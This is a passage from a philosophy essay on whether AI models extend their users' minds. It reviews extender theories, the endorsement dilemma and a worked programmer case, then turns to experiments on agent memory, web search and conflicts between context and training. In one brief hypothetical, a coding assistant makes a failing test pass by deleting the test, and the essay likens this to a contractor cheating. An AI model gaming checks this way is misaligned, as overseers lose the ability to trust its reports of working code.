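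## Whether a person who relies on a model forms one system with it

When a person works with a chatbot, the mind that would be extended is clearly hers. She is one human being, as Otto was, so nobody has to choose between instances, threads and personas. But it is harder to treat the model as part of her mind than Otto's notebook as part of his. The notebook gave Otto back what he had written in it, whereas a language model gives her sentences she has never seen before, some of them false.

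### AI extenders

*AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) defines a cognitive extender as something outside a person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to her to enable, aid, enhance or improve her cognition. It counts as an extender only if she loses all of its benefit, or more, when it is absent. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. Suppose a translator gets 60 of 100 sentences right on her own and 90 with an AI assistant. Without the assistant, she loses all of the benefit if she drops back to 60, and more than that if she drops to 50 because she is out of practice.

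The definition excludes a drug that improves concentration, because the drug works on the brain itself, and a rule of thumb that she has learned, because she now carries it in her head. It also excludes work that she hands over completely. Hernández-Orallo and Vold place extenders on a continuum and illustrate it with translation:

- In externalisation, she gives a machine a whole text and takes back the result.
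- In extension, she works with the machine regularly and interactively. She leaves it the easy passages, keeps those it tends to get wrong and corrects what makes no sense. If she knows a little of both languages, the two together do much better than either could alone.
- In internalisation, she studies the machine's translations until she has learned its methods and no longer needs it.

They write A[E] for a person A extended by a system E, and A + E for the two working as partners. A[E] is one individual with more resources, while A + E is a collective. They consider the extender's lack of autonomy crucial to this difference, because a system that does tasks on its own is a collaborator.

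Losing the benefit when a tool fails doesn't distinguish extension from mere dependence. A publisher that feeds whole novels to a machine also loses the benefit when the machine breaks down, but that is externalisation. The distinction therefore depends on the word "coupled", and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the lines are sometimes blurry. They can't use the parity principle to draw the distinction either, because they want extenders to include tools that give people abilities no brain has, and they accept that the parity argument fails for those tools.

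They sort the risks into five groups:

- Atrophy and safety: people may lose skills and be in danger when the extender fails or disappears.
- Moral status and personal identity: damage to the extender may be damage to the person, and privacy may have to cover everything that plays a role in her extended mind.
- Responsibility and trust: a manufacturer may shift the blame for errors onto the user.
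- Interference and control: an extender that models its user in order to help her think can also find out how to manipulate her.
- Education and assessment: examiners must decide whether to test a student with her extender or without it.

Based on the first group, they advise regulators that certification should cover what happens to users when an extender changes or stops working, as well as how it performs.

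### Extenders that act alone or do harm

Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject this account's assumptions that an AI system can extend a person's cognition only if it is not autonomous and that extension always enhances cognition.

The original extended mind thesis doesn't require a tool to improve a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers count Twin Otto's wrong notebook entry, which puts the museum on 51st Street, as one of his beliefs because he uses it as he would use a correct one. If most of his entries were wrong, the notebook would do him more harm than good, but it would still function as a memory. Brains hold false memories too, and we still count those as part of the mind. A definition that requires a positive effect confuses being part of a person's thinking with improving it.

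The dispute about autonomy depends on what the word means. If an autonomous system is one that carries out a task unsupervised, then parts of the brain are autonomous. For example, a person may give up trying to remember a name, only for it to come to her an hour later. She didn't direct the process that retrieved it, but that process was part of her memory. Unsupervised operation alone is therefore a poor reason to exclude an AI system.

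In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use a more demanding notion of autonomy, which they take from embodied theories of mind. An autonomous agent must be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third, and they describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. By this standard, even an assistant that works through a long job by itself is not autonomous, so Hernández-Orallo and Vold's rule would not exclude it. A philosopher who thinks that representing the world and acting on preferences is enough for agency would probably consider the assistant autonomous, and the rule would then exclude it.

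Cassinadri and Bianchini replace the single category of extender with three relationships between a person and an AI system: constitutive, complementary and substitutive. The labels suggest that the person needs the system to do the task, shares the work with it, or has it take the work over. Because these categories describe relationships rather than kinds of machine, the same assistant could have different relationships with the same person on different tasks.

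### Another hand in the work

A speaker at a conference is criticizing the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing and can't find the word he wants. A colleague suggests "abstruse," and he uses it to finish his sentence and thanks her. The opinion and the sentence are his, although she supplied part of the sentence.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, begin with this case because they think generative AI will increasingly play the colleague's part. Their word "midtended" is meant to fall between "intended", for what a person directs from within, and "extended". Midtended cognition takes place when a person intentionally makes something, another system generates parts of it, those contributions become constitutive of the person's making it, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The other system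 can also be a person, as when jazz musicians improvise together.

On their view, the coupling conditions fall short here because they rest on the assumption that only the person initiates anything. They compare an ordinary creative tool to a potter's clay, which resists and responds, so that the form of the pot emerges from the handling. They compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself in anticipation of the potter's hands. Such a tool also disrupts the usual link between smooth use and integration. A smart tennis racket that corrects a player's stroke may feel like part of her arm even while it changes what she does without her full awareness.

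They therefore consider working with generative AI closer to social cognition than to using a notebook. They do not equate it with social cognition, because they agree with Barandiaran and Almendros that these systems lack real autonomy and understanding.

Cases differ in width and depth. Width is how much of the person's context the system responds to, from the last word she typed to everything she has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, which Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call conversation, the two exchange finished pieces, such as whole texts or paragraphs. Midtended cognition starts at about the level of single words or notes. Bodily prostheses are deeper still, and links to the brain itself are deepest. Most present use of chatbots is conversation, because the person sends a request and waits for a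 complete reply. The closest existing examples they give of midtended cognition are code completion, for programmers who use it intensively, and autocompletion in office software.

The definition requires the AI system's contributions to be constitutive of the person's activity, which defenders of the embedded view deny, and it treats a sense of authorship as the sign that they are. That sense can mislead, which makes it a weak test of where the boundary lies. A tired writer who accepts a whole paragraph may feel by the next morning that she wrote it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse.

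Clark puts more weight on continuity. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans naturally tend to combine their brains with nonbiological things and think with the whole, and that accepting this should change how we view both the dangers and the hopes AI raises. *The extended hollowed mind* (2025) accepts the comparison of language models with calculators and search engines for looking things up and following procedures. It rejects the comparison for integrative reasoning, which involves bringing material together and evaluating it, because a language model can do this itself and a student can then skip the effort that would have built the skill.

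Clark wants people to be selective about what they take in from a model. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes his idea of "extended cognitive hygiene", a set of critical practices for ensuring that what people delegate improves their thinking rather than degrades it. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Extended Cognitive Hygiene*, he wants people to get better at estimating what to trust and when. This advice is sensible but awkward given Clark's own trust condition, which Otto's notebook fails once he starts to double-check it.

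### The endorsement dilemma

The awkwardness can be stated as an argument:

1. When a model gives a person an answer, she either checks it or accepts it without checking.
2. If she checks it, she does not endorse it automatically. She is consulting the model, as a court hears a witness.
3. If she accepts it without checking, she meets the condition of automatic endorsement, but the model's errors become her beliefs.
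4. So the model can be part of her mind only where its errors pass straight into her beliefs, and the more carefully she uses it, the less it is part of her.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept the second step in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They say that people should not automatically endorse a language model's output, so a well-used model fails the classical conditions and is "consulted, not extended". They add that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly by accepting output unchecked. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) discusses the extreme case, in which a person and a chatbot build up a delusion together.

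According to the dilemma, checking a model's output rules out extension, while not checking allows extension but makes it dangerous. The argument therefore can't show that models never extend anybody's mind. Someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells him may be the clearest example of an extended mind since Otto. If the argument works, it shows that extension is a poor goal for designers and users.

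Otto would also have believed a wrong address in his notebook. But most of his entries were things he had once consciously accepted, so he had screened them before writing them down, even though he didn't check them when he read them later. A person who believes a chatbot without checking does neither, and she takes in far more information than Otto did. If she accepts 200 answers a week and 2% are false, she acquires four false beliefs a week, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 196.

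*System 0* reaches the opposite conclusion to Margondai and colleagues. Using Heersmink's criteria, it argues that AI systems satisfy key conditions for being cognitive extensions. The two can agree about how people use AI and still reach different conclusions, because trust is only one of Heersmink's eight dimensions and a low score on it doesn't necessarily rule out a cognitive extension. But a user who checks everything does not meet the classical conditions, at least as Clark later stated them.

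### Checking as part of the thinking

One reply is that automatic endorsement was a condition only on beliefs, so a process can extend without it, as in Tetris. Someone doing long multiplication on paper may check every row, but the paper is still part of her calculation. Similarly, a writer can reject half of a model's suggestions while all of them, even the rejected ones, shape what she writes next.

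This is faithful to the 1998 paper but less so to Clark's later, broader use of the conditions. It also limits what the dilemma can prove, because a failure of trust no longer determines whether the person and the model share a process.

But the reply is weaker for a model than for paper. When the writer checks her multiplication, she is checking her own steps, whereas when she checks a model's argument, she is checking the model's steps, as she would with a colleague's draft. Two colleagues may influence each other constantly and still be two thinkers, like Clark's dancers. So the reply answers one objection but not the general objection about coupling.

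### Trust earned in one domain

A second response is to accept the condition and argue that a person can come to meet it sensibly. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and does not question it while things seem to be going well. She has become very good at getting round the city with it and would navigate poorly without it. She trusts it about routes and needn't ask it about anything else. Her case fits well with Clark's advice to estimate what to trust and when. The person checks a resource beforehand, decides where it is reliable, and then relies on it there without further scrutiny.

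The domain in which a person can rely on a model is hard to define. Margondai and colleagues call the frontier of AI ability jagged, because a model may exceed experts on one task and fail at another that looks no harder. The model's stated confidence may not help the user tell these tasks apart. In work from 2024 that they cite, language models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. Those were older models, but a user would need evidence that hers is better before using its confidence to decide when to check its answers.

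A good record also supports less than it seems to. Suppose she has checked 100 answers in one domain and found no mistakes. If the model's true error rate there were 3%, the chance of such a run would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048, or about one in twenty.

So she can't comfortably rule out an error rate of 3%, which would mean 30 mistakes in her next 1,000 unchecked answers. When the provider replaces the model, the record may no longer apply at all, a problem Otto didn't have with his notebook.

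None of this makes earned trust unreasonable. People rely on their own memories without checking them, despite many errors. The reply leaves the second half of the dilemma in place but reduces the risk to a level she may accept, and she will accept more risk for restaurant recommendations than for drug doses.

### Doing without the trust condition

Margondai and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the failure of the classical conditions. They prefer the idea of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's own example supports this reading. Their translator knows where the machine fails and corrects it, and they count her as extended because of how she works with it.

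There is a good argument for dropping the condition, since an unreliable memory is still part of a person's mind even if she checks everything it supplies. Complementarity gives little reason to keep the condition either. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Robert Wilson and Clark on hybrid processes whose inner and outer contributions are very different yet deeply integrated. A part that differs from the brain may well need different handling.

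An unreliable memory, however, is already inside the skull, and we had other grounds for counting it as part of the mind. For things outside the skull, the condition served to exclude the library, the search engine and the helpful stranger, so anyone who drops it needs another way to exclude them. A junior doctor might constantly ask an experienced colleague for advice, weigh what he tells her, and lose all the benefit when he is on holiday. On Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, he is not part of her mind because he is autonomous. If Cassinadri and Bianchini are right that autonomy is no barrier, that reason for excluding him is lost as well.

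A defender who combines the two revisions, dropping both trust and non-autonomy, must either find a third criterion or accept that some colleagues are parts of each other's minds. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo offer depth as a criterion and accept this result for the jazz musicians, whose contributions interlock note by note. Zhao's criteria, which also omit trust, count the secretary as part of the executive's mind.

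### A programmer and her assistant

Suppose the shop that sold the broken kettles employs a programmer to maintain its website. Her coding assistant suggests the next few words or lines in grey as she types, and she presses a key to accept them. She can also ask it questions about the code, or give it a whole task and look at the result later. At the start of each session it reads a file of project rules she wrote, such as storing all prices in pence.

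The assistant does well on constancy. In one month, she used it in 38 of the 40 working sessions (95%) in which it could have helped. (All figures in this case are invented.) She doesn't decide to consult it each time, because the suggestions appear as she types.

The model does nearly as well on accessibility. Its suggestions arrive in under a second. They are unavailable when the user has no signal or the provider's servers are down, but Otto's notebook was sometimes unavailable too, such as when he was in the shower. Outages every afternoon would begin to cast doubt on whether the model meets Clark and Chalmers's accessibility condition.

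Automatic endorsement depends on what she is writing:

| Kind of code | Suggestions accepted | Accepted without checking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting dates and text | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Database queries | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Refunds and payments | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 650 | 470 | 72% |

The overall figure of 72% doesn't describe any of the three. With formatting she is about as unguarded as Otto, while with payments she treats the assistant as a witness, reading each line and running tests. If 1% of the unchecked formatting code is faulty, she gets about four faults a month. If 10% of the unchecked database code is faulty, she gets nine, although she accepted less than a quarter as much of it unchecked. The dilemma is therefore mildest with formatting, where she trusts the assistant most, and worst with database code, where she accepts more unchecked than the assistant's record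 justifies.

Almost nothing the assistant suggests has her past endorsement, because she has never seen those lines before. The exception is the file of rules, which contains only what she has consciously accepted.

This difference also matters for whether she has any extended beliefs. Otto's address was on the page before he looked. If a colleague asks the programmer over lunch how the website rounds a refund, and she has never read that function, the assistant could give her an answer in a moment, but it would have to generate that answer and might generate a different one tomorrow. Human memory also reconstructs what it recalls, so this is a difference of degree, but Otto's page is much more stable. If she says "I'd have to ask", she resembles the diary owner who says "I don't know" without opening the diary. The rule about pence is a better candidate for a belief stored outside her head,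 and would be even if the file were on paper.

Among processes, the grey suggestions are the best case for a single system. Each one depends on what she has just typed and affects the next words she types, so Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would probably call this midtended. Handing over a task and reviewing the result later counts as conversation on their scale and as externalisation on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's. The same assistant can therefore be part of her programming at ten o'clock and act like a contractor at eleven, when she hands it a task. Somebody who prefers the embedded view can still describe the ten o'clock case as skilled use of a very responsive tool, and her figures for the month would not prove him wrong.

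### Whether the pair is an agent

If a programmer is an agent, then the programmer plus a suggestion tool is certainly an agent too. An agent's parts don't have to be agents themselves; neurons aren't. Telakivi and colleagues describe AI extenders as non-autonomous parts of a hybrid system that is autonomous as a whole. But this doesn't mean that coupling has created a new agent. Without the tool, the programmer would still have her aims but pursue them more slowly. The autonomy of the whole is hers, and A[E] is best read as the same person with greater abilities.

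The claim is more interesting when the person lacks something that agency requires. According to Telakivi and colleagues, a moral agent must be able to make free choices, to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to be moved to act on that deliberation. Riku, one of their imagined users, cares about other people's feelings but can't read them, so he doesn't notice when he has upset someone and can't consider what to do about it. A helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices gives him this information, so he meets the second condition in a range of social situations where he didn't before. In those situations, the person and the tool together count as a moral agent, though neither does alone.

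An autonomous assistant is harder to classify. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would say that once it does tasks on its own, the programmer and the assistant are A + E, two parties working together. On Cassinadri and Bianchini's view, the assistant could still extend her cognition. Something can be both a part and an agent, as a committee member is, but a committee is a group, and the claim here is that the assistant is part of one individual's mind.

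Suppose a programmer asks her AI assistant to make a failing test pass, and it deletes the test. This conflict alone doesn't prove that there are two agents, because people also have conflicts within themselves, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights a cigarette. But the smoker has to live with both desires, while the programmer can read the assistant's log, reverse the change and switch to another assistant. She treats it as she would a contractor who had cheated, which is good evidence that it is outside her for this task, whether or not we call it an agent.

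Extension may also run the other way, with a machine at the centre and people among its resources. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* calls this human-extended machine cognition and uses it to challenge Clark's view that human thinking stays centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, and that the organism is "currently the most active element". If the assistant takes 120 steps to rebuild the checkout page and stops three times to ask the programmer for a decision, she is not the most active element by number of steps. That doesn't settle the matter, because she set the goal and can cancel the job. But the word "currently" makes Clark's claim depend on how the work is shared, and the claim may already be wrong for delegated tasks.

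### Who answers for the result

The programmer accepts a suggestion for a database query without reading it. The query counts some returned kettles twice, so the shop refunds 30 customers twice. If the assistant was part of her thinking, the error looks like her own slip, like misremembering a figure. If she was consulting the assistant, she relied on bad advice, and we would ask whether relying on it was reasonable.

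The difference is smaller than it looks, because we also ask whether it was reasonable for someone to rely on their own memory. We blame a nurse who gives a dose from memory when the chart is on the wall. In either case, it matters what the programmer knew about how well the assistant had handled queries before, whether she had time to check, and whether her employer had told her to accept suggestions faster.

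Hernández-Orallo and Vold worry that if everyone regards the user as merely enhanced by the tool, the developer's share of responsibility may shrink, since the user plausibly remains responsible. A company could even have an incentive to put an extended human in a job that the law bars autonomous systems from doing, so that a person who adds little takes the blame. They therefore warn regulators against regulating only autonomous systems. But a maker doesn't escape liability because its product has become part of a person. A pacemaker's manufacturer is still liable for a faulty device, even though it is inside the patient. The shift of blame they fear would rest on a bad inference that the extended mind thesis doesn't require.

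Telakivi and colleagues also imagine people whose extenders damage their agency. Reko buys an assistant to plan his crowded days, and after a while its prompts determine his decisions, so he no longer chooses freely. Jari's memory enhancer sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened, and he starts to reason about right and wrong from false premises.

Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in how we describe such cases. We readily say that Riku with his helmet is a moral agent, which makes the helmet part of the system that has the agency. But we would rather say that Reko is a moral agent whom the technology is holding back, which leaves the assistant outside that system, even though both people are coupled to devices that do part of their thinking. Telakivi and colleagues defend the asymmetry by distinguishing what makes up a cognitive system from what makes up an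 agent. Both devices could be part of a cognitive system, but only Riku's could be part of an agent. Their test for being part of an agent is whether the device contributes to the capacities that make someone a moral agent.

One objection is that Reko's assistant served him well at first, so on their test it may have moved from inside the agent to outside even though he used it in the same way, every day, on the same phone. People also seem to get credit under the test for their devices' successes while being excused from the failures. But we treat brains in a similar way. A compulsion arises in a person's own brain, yet we may say that it stops her from acting as she would choose. If that is right for compulsions, then knowing whether the programmer's mind includes her assistant will not tell us whether she is to blame for the refunds.

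Telakivi and colleagues therefore assign responsibility case by case, sometimes to the designer and sometimes to the user. It depends partly on whether the user chose the device knowing its risks, and that choice becomes less free as ordinary life comes to depend on the technology. Reko could stop using his assistant, but he may find it hard to plan for himself again.

### Changing the assistant and changing the person

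In 1998 Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook would then be closer to damaging his brain than to petty theft. Hernández-Orallo and Vold apply the idea to AI. They say that nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission, or remove part of it because the user can no longer afford it. They cite Heersmink's claim that an artefact's moral status is proportional to how much the person depends on it and how integrated they are with it. They also say that what a person creates with the AI should belong to that person alone, rather than being shared as it normally would be between partners.

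A language model is hard to protect in this way because many people use the same one. If a provider changes the weights, the assistant changes for everyone who relies on it. One user may want the old version back while another needs the new one because it is safer. If each had the same rights over the model as over her own brain, the provider would violate someone's rights whether or not it made the change. The claim is easier to apply to things that belong to one person, such as the programmer's file of rules or a record of her past conversations. Losing those would also be more like Otto losing his notebook.

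Tying this protection to the coupling conditions would, strangely, give someone who believes everything her chatbot tells her a stronger claim against its removal than someone who checks its answers, even though both may depend on it equally for their work. Dependence seems a better basis for the protection than trust, and a defender of the embedded view can accept it. For example, taking away a blind man's guide dog seriously wrongs him even if the dog is not part of his mind.

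Telakivi and colleagues report that Robert Clowes, Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink similarly think the largest open questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether we call an AI extender part of a person's mind or only a causal influence on it. The two sides still accuse each other of misjudging how serious these issues are. Defenders of the extended view say their opponents overlook threats to a person's autonomy and dignity, while defenders of the embedded view say their opponents treat damage to a material object as if it were an attack on a person.

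Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) report in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many users protested, and Bye and Kuhlmann object that commentators treated the protests as symptoms of dependency rather than as testimony about what the users were losing. The testimony is good evidence that something in the interaction mattered to these people, but it can't show that the model was part of their minds, since people also grieve for colleagues and houses.

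Reko's case raises another difficulty for Hernández-Orallo and Vold's requirement of permission. If his assistant has taken over his choices, removing it might restore his agency, but he might refuse permission. Asking him is still the right place to start, though the assistant may be helping him write his answer.

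## Experiments on models: removing, contradicting and altering memory

Researchers can delete an AI agent's memory store and run the same task again, or give the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. Nobody could tamper with Otto's notebook in these ways without wronging him. Most of these researchers want to build better agents, and few designed their experiments to test the extended mind thesis, so we have to work out which coupling condition, if any, each result bears on.

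### Taking the memory or the tool away

*RecMem* (2026) describes a memory system with separate layers for raw records of past interactions, summaries of episodes, and facts. The researchers removed one layer at a time and had a language model grade the agent's answers. The score fell from 81.10 to 51.88 without the raw records, to 70.58 without the facts, and to 79.94 without the summaries.

The last drop is small, but the agent may still have made good use of the summaries. According to *RecMem*, the facts can partly replace them, much as Inga could rely on her memory instead of a notebook. A removal experiment measures only what the agent cannot replace, which may be much less than what it uses.

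The drop in score after a part is removed can also exaggerate that part's contribution. Without the tree-shaped memory of *ActiveMem* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 54.49% to 44.53% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 84.39% to 69.88% on BigCodeBench, a programming test. Some of that loss could come from separating parts that had adapted to each other. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), an agent trained in separate stages to keep a memory and to answer questions scored 11.2 points lower on average than one that learned both together, although the two agents had the same parts.

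The clearest comparison for tools is in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026). They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' training ended, and 200 about things any large model should know. Every question had a "not enough information" option. Each model answered the questions once with its maker's web search available and once without. On the news questions, GPT-5 mini got 83% right with search and 37% without, Grok 4 Fast 83% and 24%, and Mistral Small 42% and 39%.

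Choosing "not enough information" counted as a wrong answer. Without search, GPT-5 mini chose it for half of the news questions and got 72% of the others right. Much of its drop in accuracy therefore came from declining to answer, as Otto might if somebody took his notebook and asked him for the address.

These losses are easier to interpret when compared with the effects of other changes. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 701 tasks that an agent has to complete over several sessions. For example, the agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in the next. Averaged over five kinds of task, GPT-5-mini solved 16% with the full history of earlier sessions in its context window, 12% to 14% with five external memory systems, and 17% to 20% with four kinds of retrieval. GPT-4.1-mini solved only 9% with the full history in its context window.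 Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-4.1-mini therefore lowered the score more than moving the history out of the context window did.

Despite that average, the difference was large in long web searches, where the record of a single session could exceed 120,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini solved 6% of these tasks with the full history in context and 28% with a simple keyword search over it. The main comparison doesn't include an agent without both history and store, so it shows where memory works best but not how much the agent needs it.

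*Harness the Memory* (2026) reran two of the five kinds of task with Qwen3-8B. With the benchmark's own keyword search as its memory, Qwen3-8B met 3.8% of the requirements in planning group trips, where GPT-5-mini had met 45%. It solved 15% of 40 mathematics tasks and GPT-5-mini solved 18%, a difference of about one task. The two teams may have used different set-ups, but a weaker model clearly lowers scores far more on some tasks than on others.

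A survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), nevertheless says that whether an agent has a memory often matters more than which model it uses. It bases this partly on a drop in task completion in *MemoryArena* from over 80% to roughly 45%. The main *MemoryArena* results, from He and colleagues, show no such drop, and no agent in them fully solved more than 60% of any kind of task. The survey's claim may hold for particular agents, but these experiments do not show that it holds generally.

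### Three agents with the same drop

Removal bears on constancy, because an agent that never consulted its store would lose nothing without it. But the size of the drop also depends on whether the agent accepts what it finds, and on how much better the store is than the weights. If these work independently, then

drop = c × e × (s − w)

Here c is the share of questions on which the agent consults the memory store, e is the share of those on which it accepts what it finds, s is how often the store is right, and w is how often the agent is right without it. Suppose the shop that sold the broken kettles tests three agents on questions about its products, using a memory store that is right 90% of the time. The figures are invented.

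| | Consults the store (c) | Accepts what it finds (e) | Right without the store (w) | Right with the store | Drop on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 30% | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Agent B | 100% | 90% | 70% | 88% | 18 points |
| Agent C | 30% | 100% | 30% | 48% | 18 points |

Agent A always consults the store but usually gives its own answer, so it fails the condition of automatic endorsement. Agent B accepts almost everything in the store, but removing the store hurts it no more than Agent A because its weights already hold most of the answers. Agent C accepts whatever it reads in the store but seldom consults it, so it fails the condition of constancy. Only Agent B resembles Otto, even though removing the store gives the same result for all three.

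Real agents will not fit the formula exactly, since a good agent consults its store mainly when its own answer would be wrong. Researchers still can't infer the rate of endorsement from the drop. They have to measure separately how often an agent consults its store and whether it accepts what it finds.

### How often a model looks

Pathirage and Srijomkwan recorded when each model chose to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, which explains why it lost so little accuracy when they took its search tool away. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly.

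On the other 152 news questions, Mistral Small chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though it could have searched the web. This is much like the diary owner in Clark and Chalmers who says "I don't know" without opening her diary. Mistral Small had the same access to web search as the other models in this set-up, but did not use it constantly.

The high search rates are partly due to the wording of the questions. More than half of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent", but only one general question did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with a hint and 82% of those without one. For Grok 4 Fast, the rates were 99% and 77%. An agent that consults its notes only when a question sounds topical has a weaker claim to constancy than the overall rate suggests.

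The instructions also differed. Most of the models were told to search only for current or obscure facts, but a flaw in the test code kept this instruction from reaching GPT-5 mini. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but their code could not reliably detect when those two models searched.

As with the trip planner's store, the constancy rate also depends on when a search counts as relevant. If a search is relevant only where the weights lack the answer, GPT-5 mini's rate is about 92%. If it is relevant wherever the web has the answer, the 200 general questions count too, and the rate falls to 185 out of 400, or 46%. Clark and Chalmers do not say which they mean. They did not have to choose in Otto's case, because the museum's address was only in his notebook.

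Some models search far more than they need to. In *SAAS* (2026), agents rewarded only for correct final answers searched on every question that they could have answered from their weights. Agents trained with a method meant to discourage needless searches did so on 60.6% of these questions on average. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models made 0.620 searches per question on average, although 0.364 would have been enough if each model had stopped as soon as it reached a correct answer. Accuracy peaked at around seven searches and then declined.

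Engineers treat this as waste, but it does not count against constancy. A person who looks up her own telephone number every time she needs it relies on her address book more constantly than Otto relies on his notebook. Constant reliance can therefore occur without good judgement. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on long research questions and found that the most accurate, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 search calls, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33.

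*Learning to Remember* reports the highest rate of use for a memory store. Its trained agent answered questions about a ledger and consulted its structured memory in all 952 recorded runs. It used only that memory in 878 runs and also searched the original text in the other 74. This agent resembles Otto more closely than any of the web searchers do, because it built up its memory itself. But the researchers had trained it to consult that memory for questions about stored information, so the result shows that developers can train constancy into an agent, not that agents generally have it.

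### When a passage contradicts the weights

Giving a model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training comes closest to measuring automatic endorsement. The benchmark ClashEval tested 2024 models on such conflicts, and later work has examined more closely what determines whether a model follows the passage or its training.

*Task Matters* (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned, some more plausible than others. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, a contradictory passage lowered accuracy, and a plausible one lowered it more than an implausible one. When models were instructed to ignore their beliefs and rely only on the passage, every model still did worse if the passage contradicted its training. Only tasks that required no knowledge, mostly copying from the passage, were unaffected.

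A model's resistance to a passage that contradicts it also depends on how certain the knowledge in its weights is, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026). That certainty depends on how often the fact appeared in training and whether it appeared in one version or several competing ones. The paper estimates the first from monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page and the second from how often people have edited the matching Wikidata entry. Either can matter more, depending on the subject. For facts that change, such as who is prime minister, how often the model had seen the fact mattered more than how often editors had revised it.

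A model that believes plausible passages and doubts absurd ones could still meet Clark's trust condition, which requires only more or less automatic acceptance. Inga also rejects some of what her memory supplies. If she seemed to remember that the Museum of Modern Art was in Alaska, she would assume that she had mixed something up. A model that rejects a passage only where its training left it certain behaves much as a person does when a note contradicts something she knows well.

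A model can also partly accept a competing passage. A keynote lecture, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), describes a score for how far such a passage shifts the whole range of answers the model is likely to give. The score can capture cases where a passage makes a wrong answer more likely without making it the model's first choice. Otto's case has no obvious counterpart, because it considers only whether he walks to 53rd Street.

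These experiments have two weaknesses as tests of endorsement. The first is that the prompt often specifies which source to use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives the example of a film directed by Gus Trikonis according to the model's training, but by David Nutter according to a document the model is given. The correct answer is Nutter if the model is instructed to answer from the document, and Trikonis if it is instructed to answer from its own knowledge. A model that answers "Nutter" when told to use the document may only be following instructions, without endorsing the document's claim.

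More tellingly, models could not fully disregard a passage even when the task called for their own knowledge. The passage's influence is more automatic than Otto's trust in his notebook, because he could decide to stop relying on it. But this looks more like distraction than belief. If someone calls out random numbers while a cashier is counting coins, some may end up in her total, but we wouldn't call that person part of her memory.

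The second weakness is that the experimenter supplies the passages. The model did not write them and has never relied on them before, so the tests measure its trust in an unfamiliar source. It is more like a tourist with a guidebook than like Otto. Altered entries in an agent's own memory can also change its later behaviour because, as He and colleagues describe it, the agent's actions depend on what its memory contains. The trust condition concerns the rate at which agents accept their own notes, which could be higher or lower than the rate for a stranger's passage.

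### Electric power and interventions in both directions

If an agent performs worse after its memory is removed, that shows only that it depends on the memory, which Rupert's embedded view also predicts. Cutting the power to the computers that run the shop's agent would cause a larger drop than any memory experiment, because the agent would answer no messages at all, yet nobody thinks the electricity is part of its reasoning.

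Changing the content of a memory store is more informative than removing the store. If the shop's stored refund policy changes from thirty days to sixty, the agent starts to approve refunds that it would have refused the day before. A change in voltage might slow or stop the agent, but would not make it approve one refund and refuse another. The store therefore guides the agent's choices in a way that the power supply does not. But a manager who tells the agent about the new policy also guides its choices in this way, and we would not count her as part of the agent.

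An intervention in the other direction would change what the agent does and check whether the store changes to match. In the shopping tasks in *MemoryArena*, for example, researchers could make the agent buy a different camera in the first session, look at what its memory then contains, and see whether it chooses a different lens in the second. The power supply would fail this test, like the oxygen in Otto's room, and so would ordinary web search, because neither the current nor the web pages change with the camera the agent buys.

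Such a pair of experiments would distinguish a store that records the agent's own history from a background condition and from a source the agent only reads. It would also bear on past endorsement, which the other experiments barely address, because the entry would result from something the agent had done. It still would not establish constitution. Mutual manipulability has the same limit, since an agent and a customer who exchange messages also affect each other.

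### How models describe their own boundary

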